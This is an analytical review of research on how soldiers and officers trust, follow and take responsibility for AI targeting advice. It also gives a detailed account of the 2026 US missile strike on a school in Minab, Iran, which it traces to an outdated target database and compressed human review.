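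### Australian cadets and unreliable labels

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues studied the simpler decision of whether to shoot one person. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each played a gunner in a shelter who controlled a weapon remotely to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission.

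The cadets watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds each and could shoot by clicking a mouse. In half of the clips, someone in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the others, a man or a woman walked past and produced a gun or a phone. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers scored shooting as correct if the person produced a weapon and as incorrect otherwise.

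Some clips had text labels, either correct or incorrect, that imitated the output of image-recognition software, and others had none. The labels did not recommend anything, but one that identified a camera would have given a cadet a reason to hold fire.

The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27. The labels still had no significant effect. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

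| | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The paper attaches these percentages to the clips with the rifle and the camera, but they average out at its totals for all the clips, so they probably cover both series.)

The experiment is too small to support the conclusion by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues that some of the ethical concern about such software is unwarranted or premature. In the clear video, each percentage covers about 216 decisions, so the 2.7-point difference between correct and incorrect labels has a margin of error of roughly eight points. Correct labels could therefore have improved accuracy by as much as ten points without the researchers detecting it. In the blurred video, the margin is about 12 points. An earlier pilot study by much the same team suggested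 that labels have some influence, and the later experiments neither confirm this nor rule it out.

The paper also concludes that the cadets hesitated to shoot, but its own figures suggest the opposite. When the person from the cabin wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the researchers' model put the chance of a correct decision in clear video at 94 per cent if the person held a rifle and only 32 per cent if they held a camera. The correct decision about the camera was to hold fire, so about two-thirds of cadets would have shot someone holding one. The researchers attribute the low figure to the camera's unusual shape.

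The claim of hesitation comes from two other percentages for the clear video. According to the paper, cadets were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. If half of the clips showed a weapon, these figures don't fit the overall accuracy of 77.6 per cent. They do fit if 96.1 per cent of decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9 per cent of decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, cadets fired in about 68 per cent of the clips and shot roughly four in ten of the unarmed people. The results for the blurred clips are similar. The study is therefore poor evidence that soldiers are naturally restrained.

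The experiment does show how quickly people can lose trust in software. Many cadets said they stopped believing the labels once they had seen the software make a mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues treat this as a sign that trust in AI is fragile. In this experiment it was also good judgment, because the labels were wrong as often as they were right and cadets lost nothing by ignoring them. The researchers suggest testing software that is right 80 per cent of the time. With such software, the same reaction could lead to worse decisions.

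The clips didn't vary the number of bystanders or the military value of the target. The experiment therefore concerns distinction, and can't be used to estimate how cadets weigh civilian deaths against military advantage.

### What senior American officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment that varied civilian deaths. In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe something by several attributes, vary them at random, and estimate how much each one affects people's answers. Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. They read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength.

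Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The versions differed in where the technology operated, its purpose, its precision, how autonomous it was, how many civilians died, how many soldiers it saved, how much it contributed to the mission, who regulated it and which other country used it.

The civilian toll had the largest effect on trust. Trust was 0.31 lower (about 1.2 points on the original scale) for the deadliest systems than for a system that killed no more than two civilians. Full autonomy, rather than control shared with a person, lowered trust by 0.09. Maximum rather than moderate precision raised it by 0.11, and a high rather than medium contribution to the mission raised it by 0.05.

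An attribute that varies more will usually appear to matter more, so these numbers are not exchange rates. One officer described the worst cases as causing 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties, which means the civilian toll varied about a thousandfold, while the mission's success moved only one step, from medium to high. If the deadliest system had killed 20 civilians, the effect on choices would probably have been much smaller.

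A toll of 200 to 220 civilian deaths lowered trust about as much as saving the same number of soldiers raised it. Trust fell once a system killed more than 20 to 22 civilians, whether it contributed little or a great deal to the mission. The officer who mentioned the worst cases said civilian casualties would be acceptable if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. These answers are consistent with the surveys in which members of the public favoured their own soldiers without ignoring foreign civilians.

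Every version of the experiment involved AI, so it cannot show whether officers would have judged an ordinary weapon less harshly for killing the same number of civilians. The officers also rated their trust in the technology already knowing its results, whereas a commander has to approve a strike before anyone knows who will die. Lushenko argues that his results contradict claims that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The officers did not express uncritical trust, but people can be sceptical of software in a survey and still follow its advice at work.

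### Why the experiments disagree

The Israeli personnel preferred human officers to software, and the Australian cadets largely ignored the machine's labels. But in the drone experiment, people switched to a robot's answer in most cases where it differed from their own, even though the robot's advice was random. The researchers measured different things, which makes these results easier to reconcile.

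In the drone experiment, Holbrook and his colleagues compared the robot's advice with each participant's own first answer. In the Israeli study, Shereshevsky and his co-authors compared software with human officers. One soldier could fit both descriptions. Suppose a soldier would approve 70 of 100 mistaken proposals from human officers and 60 of 100 from software. The soldier would count as averse to software in the Israeli comparison, but would still have failed to catch 60 of the software's mistakes.

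A lower approval rate for software therefore can't rule out automation bias. To rule it out, researchers would have to show that participants reject nearly all the recommendations they could recognise as wrong. The West Point study came closer to testing this, but its cadets followed some wrong advice.

Participants also differed in what they could check. Those who glimpsed a symbol for less than a second could compare the robot's answer only with their memory. The Australian cadets could watch the person on screen for about 20 seconds, and they were confident in their decisions even when wrong. People who trust what they see have less reason to accept a label. When the video became blurred, fewer cadets said that the labels had no effect on them, which fits this explanation, although their decisions did not measurably change.

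Information about reliability probably mattered as much. In both the drone experiment and the Australian one, the machine was right about half of the time. The robot's partners had heard that it was programmed for the task and never learned how often it was right, and they trusted it too much. The cadets could see some of the labels' mistakes, and many then disregarded the labels.

People may also come to an experiment with opinions about military software. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that their cadets already distrusted AI because of news from Gaza and Ukraine and the well-known errors of chatbots. Israeli personnel may have had stronger views, since some of the most widely reported systems belong to their own army. An officer who has heard that a system makes mistakes might reject its proposals in an experiment, but it is hard to predict what the same officer would do after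 months without a reported error.

An experiment that begins when a proposal appears on the screen can measure only part of the software's influence. An officer who rejects half of the proposals may still be working from a list that a human team would never have drawn up. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) question whether such systems merely assist human decisions, drawing on Israel's reported use of them since October 2023.

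### Approval rates and the number of strikes

Even if soldiers are more sceptical of software than of people, they may approve many more strikes with it because it can propose many more targets. Suppose human analysts propose 100 targets in a month and soldiers approve 60 per cent, or 60 strikes. If software then proposes 1,000 targets in a month and soldiers approve only 45 per cent, that is 450 strikes. To keep the number at 60, they would have to reject 94 per cent of the proposals.

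If each strike is expected to kill two civilians, the expected toll rises from 120 to 900. The soldiers might be most sceptical of the strikes with the highest civilian harm, as the Israeli personnel were. But even if their scepticism halved the average toll per strike, the expected toll would be 450, nearly four times as high as before.

Shereshevsky separates these two effects and considers the scale of targeting the more profound danger. As an illustration, he compares a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day, which would amount to 18,250 in a year. He stresses that this part of his argument is theoretical and does not follow from his experiments.

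Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany argue that the law of war has always depended partly on armies being unable to do everything it permits. The law doesn't oblige armies to strike every lawful target, and they have held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. If software removes the shortage of targets, an army can cause far more destruction through lawful strikes alone. Shereshevsky expects this to matter most in wars between bitter enemies, where armies have less moral or practical reluctance to strike.

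Some reported figures are in the range of his illustration. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the military once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cautions that producing targets faster does not establish an equal increase in strikes. Georgia Tech (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that US forces struck a thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran, but this figure doesn't show how many they would have struck without the software. A large air force would have spent weeks preparing targets for the first day of a planned war anyway.

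Whether more proposed targets lead to more strikes depends on what an army is short of. If it has plenty of aircraft and bombs but few targets, faster software will probably increase the number of strikes. If it can carry out only 60 strikes a month, having 1,000 proposals instead of 100 gives commanders more choice. They could pick the targets with the fewest civilians nearby, which would save lives, or the targets that are quickest to approve.

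Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI generated targets in Gaza at unprecedented speed, made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions, and so helped Israel kill more Palestinians than ever before. Shereshevsky, by contrast, leaves open whether a state in such a war would have caused much less destruction without the software, or would have pursued widespread targeting with whatever human staff it had. To find out, researchers would need the army's records of proposed targets, strikes and available munitions from before and after it adopted the software, because approval rates from an experiment can't answer this question.

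Shereshevsky and Shany consider, among other remedies, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision support software. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow it only against high-value targets. A fixed number would work much like the casualty cut-off values that US forces once used, except that exceeding it would make the strike presumptively illegal instead of sending the decision to a more senior officer.

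Limiting the expected deaths from each strike does not limit the number of strikes. In the example above, all 450 strikes would comply with a limit of five expected deaths each, but together they would still be expected to kill 900 people. Restricting the software to high-value targets would limit the number of strikes more directly, but only if armies could not keep broadening what counts as high value. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define. He also warns that a stricter rule could encourage the defending side to place more of its fighters and equipment among civilians.

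## Who is blamed for an automated strike, and how does the decision affect the person who makes it?

If software recommends a strike that kills a family living next to the target, people may blame the operator who approved it, the commander, the engineers or the software itself. Blame can also influence the decision beforehand, because an operator who expects to be blamed for holding fire has a reason to launch. Operators may feel more or less responsible for a strike than others think they are.

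### A child in the blast zone

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, uses a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and military commanders and their legal advisers have approved a missile strike on them. The strike could kill a child in the blast zone, but cancelling it could allow the terrorists to carry out their attack.

The researchers ran three surveys, with 720, 549 and 556 participants. In the first, each person read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. They said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated how much blame the decision-maker deserved, from 0 to 100. Participants judged the pilot and the machines differently, though few thought either choice was wrong.

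| Share who called the decision wrong | Launched | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 15% | 26% |
| Drone or AI | 28% | 20% |

Blame followed the same pattern. Overall, respondents assigned more blame for cancelling than for launching, but the difference was about 14 points larger for the pilot than for the machines. In the second survey, which compared the pilot with the AI alone, this gap was about 19 points. Both effects are small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

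One possible explanation is that people expect different things of humans and machines. To check this, the researchers asked participants in the second and third surveys what the decision-maker should do, and only then revealed what it did. About 83 per cent wanted a launch when the decision-maker was the pilot or the AI, and 80 per cent when it was the drone. Because these figures are similar, Malle and his co-authors prefer another explanation, that people accept different justifications from humans and machines. A pilot follows an approved plan by launching and defies it by cancelling, but people may see a machine as outside the chain of command.

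The third survey tested this by giving some pilots full authority to decide. The regular pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, compared with only 8.5 points more for the pilot with full authority. That fits the explanation, although the result fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also removed the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, and the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant. The survey may have been too small to detect the difference, and Malle and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

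A bigger problem is that the researchers excluded people from the first survey for explaining that a machine can't be a moral agent. This removed 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and about half of those who read about the drone. Nobody who read about the pilot could be excluded for that reason, so the groups were no longer fully comparable. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between launching and cancelling, since most of the excluded people gave the machine little or no blame. But the published figures describe only people who are willing to blame a machine. If half the readers give a machine zero blame for either choice, a ten-point difference among the rest becomes a five-point difference overall.

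The pattern puts pressure on a human pilot to fire. In the earlier threshold model, a crew needed to be 90 per cent sure of the target when bystanders were present. If the extra blame for cancelling bothers the crew half as much as losing the target would, the threshold falls to (4 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 5, or 80 per cent, the same as for a man standing alone, because the fear of blame offsets the concern for bystanders. This would apply only where the public wants the strike, as most participants did here, since a pilot who refused to bomb a wedding might be praised.

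Later work supports the finding about expectations better than the one about blame. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) review research on life-and-death decisions and conclude that people impose the same norms on humans and machines. Findings on blame vary more. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible for a crash than a human driver, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it.

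Participants in the strike surveys judged either a person or a machine. They never judged a person who had followed a machine's advice, which is the usual situation with decision support software.

### Public support in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, studied which military uses of AI people would accept in advance. They asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries to rate six uses, three lethal and three not, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table gives the average ratings for one non-lethal use and the three lethal ones.

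| | Find supply routes in satellite images | Identify targets for air strikes | Suggest attacks during combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
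| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The fully autonomous system ranked last in every country, but only the British leaned against it on average, since the midpoint of the scale is 4 (the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place). These averages exclude people who felt unable to judge, including about a third of French respondents when asked about the autonomous system.

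The same people strongly endorsed a principle that seems to rule that system out. Italians' average agreement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control was 6.14 out of 7, yet they rated the autonomous system at 4.65. The wording probably explains part of this, because the question described a defence system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield and mentioned no civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect more opposition to an offensive weapon. The public would therefore appear firmly against autonomous weapons if a poll asked only about the principle, but mildly in favour if it described this system.

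People who thought AI would benefit society were the most supportive of its military uses. Each extra point on the seven-point benefits scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, though it predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system.

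Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents may think their country can't do without a dangerous technology. Some people may also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. That could also explain why confidence in the international order, measured on the same kind of scale, went with more support when the researchers had predicted less. This tendency, if real, would also hide some of the effect of principled opposition.

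### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the machine by taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away, and valves that workers had left closed after a test blocked the backup supply. No instrument directly showed the operators the level of cooling water, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for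 human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that this explanation leaves out the designers of the control room, the managers who skimped on maintenance and the regulators who let them. In the launcher case, the analyst would become a crumple zone if an inquiry blamed them for approving the drilling rig as a target but never asked why the software had mislabelled it or who had given the analyst 40 targets an hour to check.

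Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and press coverage of them, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The military cases described earlier fit the idea only partly. After the Patriot losses, official reviewers put much of the responsibility on training, software and communications, and the inquiry into the Vincennes found that the captain had acted prudently. An armed force that investigates itself may prefer to blame nobody, which protects both the operator and the technology.

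The strike surveys don't support Elish's idea either, since people blamed the pilot less than the machines for launching. But that pilot wasn't sharing control with software. A direct test would give people the same account of a mistaken strike and vary only how much the operator could have known or changed. If people blamed an operator who had four seconds and a label as much as one who had an hour and the full video, the result would support Elish's idea.

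*Who is controlling whom?* argues that people who keep the power to decide in security work could become "moral scapegoats" for the mistakes of the AI systems they supervise. It considers reversing the roles, so that a person acts and an AI system controls them, which would tie responsibility more closely to that person. For a drone crew, this might mean software that can block a launch but can't propose one.

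### Do people disown a choice that a machine advised?

The opposite worry is that operators feel too little responsibility. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Acting as drone operators, they had either four or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with advice from an AI system. After seeing a picture of the outcome, they rated their responsibility from −100 ("not at all") to 100 ("fully").

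In the easy cases, either there were enemies and no civilians, or there was no good reason to attack. In the hard cases, an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants attacked in about 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60 per cent of the hard ones.

Participants' average responsibility rating was 75 without the AI system and 69 with it. It was also slightly lower when they had four seconds rather than 15 (71 against 73). These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible for their decisions when they used the AI system.

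Salatino and colleagues suggest that time pressure leads people to rely too much on the machine. Their results don't show this, because the researchers reported how often participants attacked but not how often participants followed the machine's advice. Someone with four seconds to decide may feel less responsible simply because they had no time to think.

A related experiment by the same team, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), compared an aggressive AI system with a conservative one. In the hard cases, the advice influenced cadets' decisions about whether to attack. Cadets also reported feeling less responsible with either system than with no AI. Since this happened even with the system that favoured restraint, they were not just using the AI as an excuse for killing.

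*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* provides stronger evidence that people use AI to avoid responsibility. In its experiment, people who chose to involve an AI system in dividing money gave significantly less to the other person. Those with generous preferences were more likely to involve the AI, so the result is hard to explain by selfish people choosing it. A drone operator usually can't choose whether to have the software, but the commanders and governments that adopt it can.

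Elish's claim is compatible with this one because she describes how others assign blame, while these experiments measure how responsible the decision-maker feels. An operator might feel less responsible while approving a strike and still get all the blame afterward. That would be bad for civilians, because the blame would come too late to make the operator careful.

### Acting under orders

People may overstate or understate their responsibility when asked directly, so psychologists also measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions. In the usual method, a person presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

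In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent who could give painful electric shocks, and the victim. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. The commanders' sense of agency also fell in one condition, so commanders do not necessarily gain the sense of agency that their subordinates lose.

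In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) repeated the task with military participants. In the first of two studies, 39 civilian students had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when choosing freely, but 38 junior cadets showed no significant difference. It made no detectable difference whether an officer or a civilian gave the orders. In the second study, 30 senior cadets also had a weaker sense of agency under orders, while 27 privates and another group of junior cadets showed no significant difference.

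The researchers conclude that life in a strict hierarchy may weaken people's sense of agency even when they are free to choose, and that officer training may restore it. Their scoring method makes the first claim doubtful. To correct for personal differences in judging time, they subtracted each participant's average estimate from each of that person's estimates. A cadet who guessed 300 milliseconds in both conditions and one who guessed 600 in both would each score about zero, although the shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency. The scores can show that orders changed the junior cadets' estimates less than the civilians', but they don't reliably measure how much agency the cadets felt overall.

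The brain recordings in the first study also complicate the conclusion, because both cadets and civilians had a weaker electrical response to the tone when they followed orders. The researchers interpret this as a sign that participants paid less attention to the outcome of their action. By that measure, orders affected junior cadets as much as anyone else. The comparison between ranks has another weakness, because the team tested different people at different stages instead of following the same cadets through training.

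Disobedience may be especially difficult for soldiers. In the brain-imaging study *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when disobeying benefited someone else. A pilot who cancels an approved strike to save a child is in a similar position, and the public may blame the pilot more for a choice that feels less like their own.

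An operator can reject a software recommendation, unlike an order, without facing a court martial. The shock experiments, which studied orders, therefore can't show how machine advice affects the sense of agency. The Belgian drone experiment with aggressive and conservative AI systems measured this effect more directly. Cadets' implicit sense of agency rose in the hard cases, even though they reported less responsibility when they worked with either system. An army could therefore get different results from a questionnaire and a timing test when checking whether its operators still feel in charge.

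### Responsibility and later distress

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral convictions. Machine advice could ease or worsen it. An operator who feels less responsible for a strike might be less troubled by it. But someone who approved a target in four seconds, and learns a year later that the supposed launcher was a drilling rig, might be more troubled for not having looked longer.

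Salatino and her co-authors had participants rate responsibility moments after a simulated decision, but did not measure distress. To learn how real decisions affect crews, researchers would have to follow them for years and record how many strikes they approved and what they later learned about each one. The number of strikes matters because a crew that approved many more with software could end up more distressed, even if each strike troubled them less.

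## What do records of real strikes show about human review?

People can approve the wrong target even when software didn't select it. In Kabul in August 2021, American forces picked out Zemari Ahmadi's white Corolla themselves, and the military inquiry partly blamed confirmation bias for their mistake. Anyone who started watching late would have heard what others believed about the car before seeing it, so extra viewers could have made the group more confident without independently checking the target.

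The Kabul strike is a useful baseline for strikes that do involve software, because old or ambiguous information and a confident staff were enough to produce a disaster. The use of an AI system somewhere in the process therefore doesn't show that the system caused a bad strike. Investigators also have to find out whether the software changed what people did. Journalists and officials have argued about this since the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

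### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Unlike a drone, a Tomahawk cruise missile has no crew watching the target through its camera, so people had almost no chance to catch the mistake except in the review before the strike.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about the review comes from anonymous officials, while satellite images provide firmer evidence about the site.

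The school building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes satellite images that show a wall around the school from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted structures and a football field, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Reuters found in a visual investigation, published by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, that the school also had a website and had been online for years.

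The American record of the site was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets, called MIDB, in which each site has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The data that the DIA passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, still labelled the school as a military target, according to people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings (The New York Times, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*).

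At least one analyst had noticed the changes and, in 2019, recorded them in an intelligence tool that had no link to MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. The military had no reliable way to pass on what the analyst had seen, so more attentive analysts would not have solved the problem.

The reports about imagery are harder to reconcile. The Free Press Journal, citing a New York Times finding, reports that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images of that age would date from around 2019, after the football field and painted structures had appeared in commercial pictures. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or they showed these features and nobody recognised them as signs of a school. Newer images would fix the problem of outdated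 pictures but might not help officials recognise a school.

### The checks that remained

The platform staff used to develop targets displayed alerts that some records needed to be verified again. Commanders set these alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN reporting. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. That order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move, but it can leave analysts unaware that a building has become a school.

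An alert that a record is old is weak evidence against any particular target if hundreds of records carry it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 records have an alert, and three of those 600 sites are really schools or clinics. Staff would have to investigate about 200 alerts for each mistake they found. A commander in a hurry could easily start ignoring the alerts, and would be right to strike in 597 cases, but could kill a building full of people in each of the other three.

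American doctrine also provides for optional target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone began vetting these targets.

Human reviewers normally look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). But a reviewer who has only an old picture has little reason to request the comparison that would reveal the new wall.

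The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have looked at the site differently, because their job is to look for civilians, whereas most of the site's reviewers were confirming a military target. The teams help commanders check that targets are military and help draw up no-strike lists, which include schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by 90 per cent, according to Michigan Public (2026). Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site before the strike, The New Indian Express reports in its account of Bloomberg's findings. A full team might still have missed the school among so many targets.

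Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target. Confidence in its classification as military stayed high throughout, according to the same account. If all five groups relied on the same database entry, their agreement added little evidence beyond the entry itself.

Staff also had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, because negotiations collapsed shortly before the war. In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare target lists and check that each target suited the operation. Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

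Accounts of the intended target differ. In March, one person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the approved target was a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether the missile had missed it or officials had mistaken the school for it. Later accounts, which draw on officials who knew the inquiry's evidence, describe a Guard Corps facility with a wrong entry in the database. These accounts deserve more weight, but only the full report could show which record the planners used.

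### How many people died

Counts of the dead differ, partly because journalists have relied on different Iranian sources. The Minab prosecutor gave what he called a final toll in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks it down into 120 students, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports a higher figure from Iranian state media. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) includes Amnesty International's count.

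| Who counted | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as reported in March | at least 175 | "many" |
| Iranian state media, as reported in July | 182 | 168 |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 students |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |

Cohen reports that 168 children were killed, but Military Times gives at least 168 as the total number of dead. The prosecutor's toll is the most detailed and its categories add up, although he is an official of a country at war with the United States. On any of these counts, more than 100 children died.

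Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The argument about precautions is strong on the public facts, because an internet search could have revealed the school, and it is difficult to see why a military that had gathered intelligence on Iran for decades could not have run one.

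### Human error or reliance on software?

In March, former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame. They thought the compound had probably been on an American target list compiled over decades, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if it had not already been on a list. Albergotti's sources said analysts had failed to notice the changes or to record them in the right database. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human staff.

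The September accounts of the Pentagon inquiry again raised the software's possible role. Bloomberg had spoken to more than two dozen current and former officials, and those involved in the inquiry cited excessive reliance on AI as well as old intelligence, the compressed schedule and the staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data, including any gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

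These accounts are compatible. People let the database entry go out of date, and their successors may have checked it less carefully because they thought Maven would check it. The September reports make it hard to accept Albergotti's conclusion that the early suspicion of AI was simply wrong, but they don't establish that the suspicion was right. No published account shows that Maven independently picked out the school, and The Washington Post could not determine whether it was among the hundreds of sites that planners added in the last weeks before the war.

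If the staff expected Maven to catch outdated records, they showed overtrust. Taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the records were current would also be automation bias, since the school's website and newer images were public. But the experiments described earlier gave people wrong advice about something the machine was supposed to identify, while staff at Minab seem to have relied on a check that Palantir says was never its responsibility.

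CNN's reporting complicates this explanation because it describes alerts that commanders dismissed. The alerts appeared in the target-development platform, and none of the accounts establishes whether the people who relied on Maven ever saw them. One group may have expected software to find old records while another ignored the software that had found them. Training people to be more sceptical of machines would help the first group but could lead the second to dismiss more alerts.

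The sources also have their own interests. Palantir sells the software, commanders look better if an old database was at fault, and officials who opposed the staff cuts have reason to emphasise them. The New Indian Express, The Free Press Journal, Zee News and Hindustan Times all relied on the same Bloomberg investigation, so their reports aren't four separate confirmations.

To measure Maven's contribution, investigators would need to know whether staff would have checked the site again without it. A smaller staff working by hand might have used the same entry without rechecking the site, and attacked the same building. But without Maven, the military might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets in a few days, and analysts might have had longer to look at each one.

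After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. This suggests that software could have done such a check before the war if someone had asked for it. Nobody has published how many of the anomalies were real errors, or how many errors the functions miss. Staff who expect the functions to catch everything could repeat the mistake.

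The military has been slow to learn from the strike in other ways. In the third and last stage of a standard damage assessment, analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews from its investigation. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Even so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran may not have learned what went wrong at Minab.

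### How much review would 1,000 targets need?

Suppose two people each spend 20 minutes on every target. For 1,000 targets that comes to

1,000 × 2 × 20 minutes = 40,000 minutes,

or about 667 person-hours. If they had to do it all within 24 hours, 28 people would have to be reviewing at every moment of the day and night. Over four days of 12-hour shifts, 14 people could do it.

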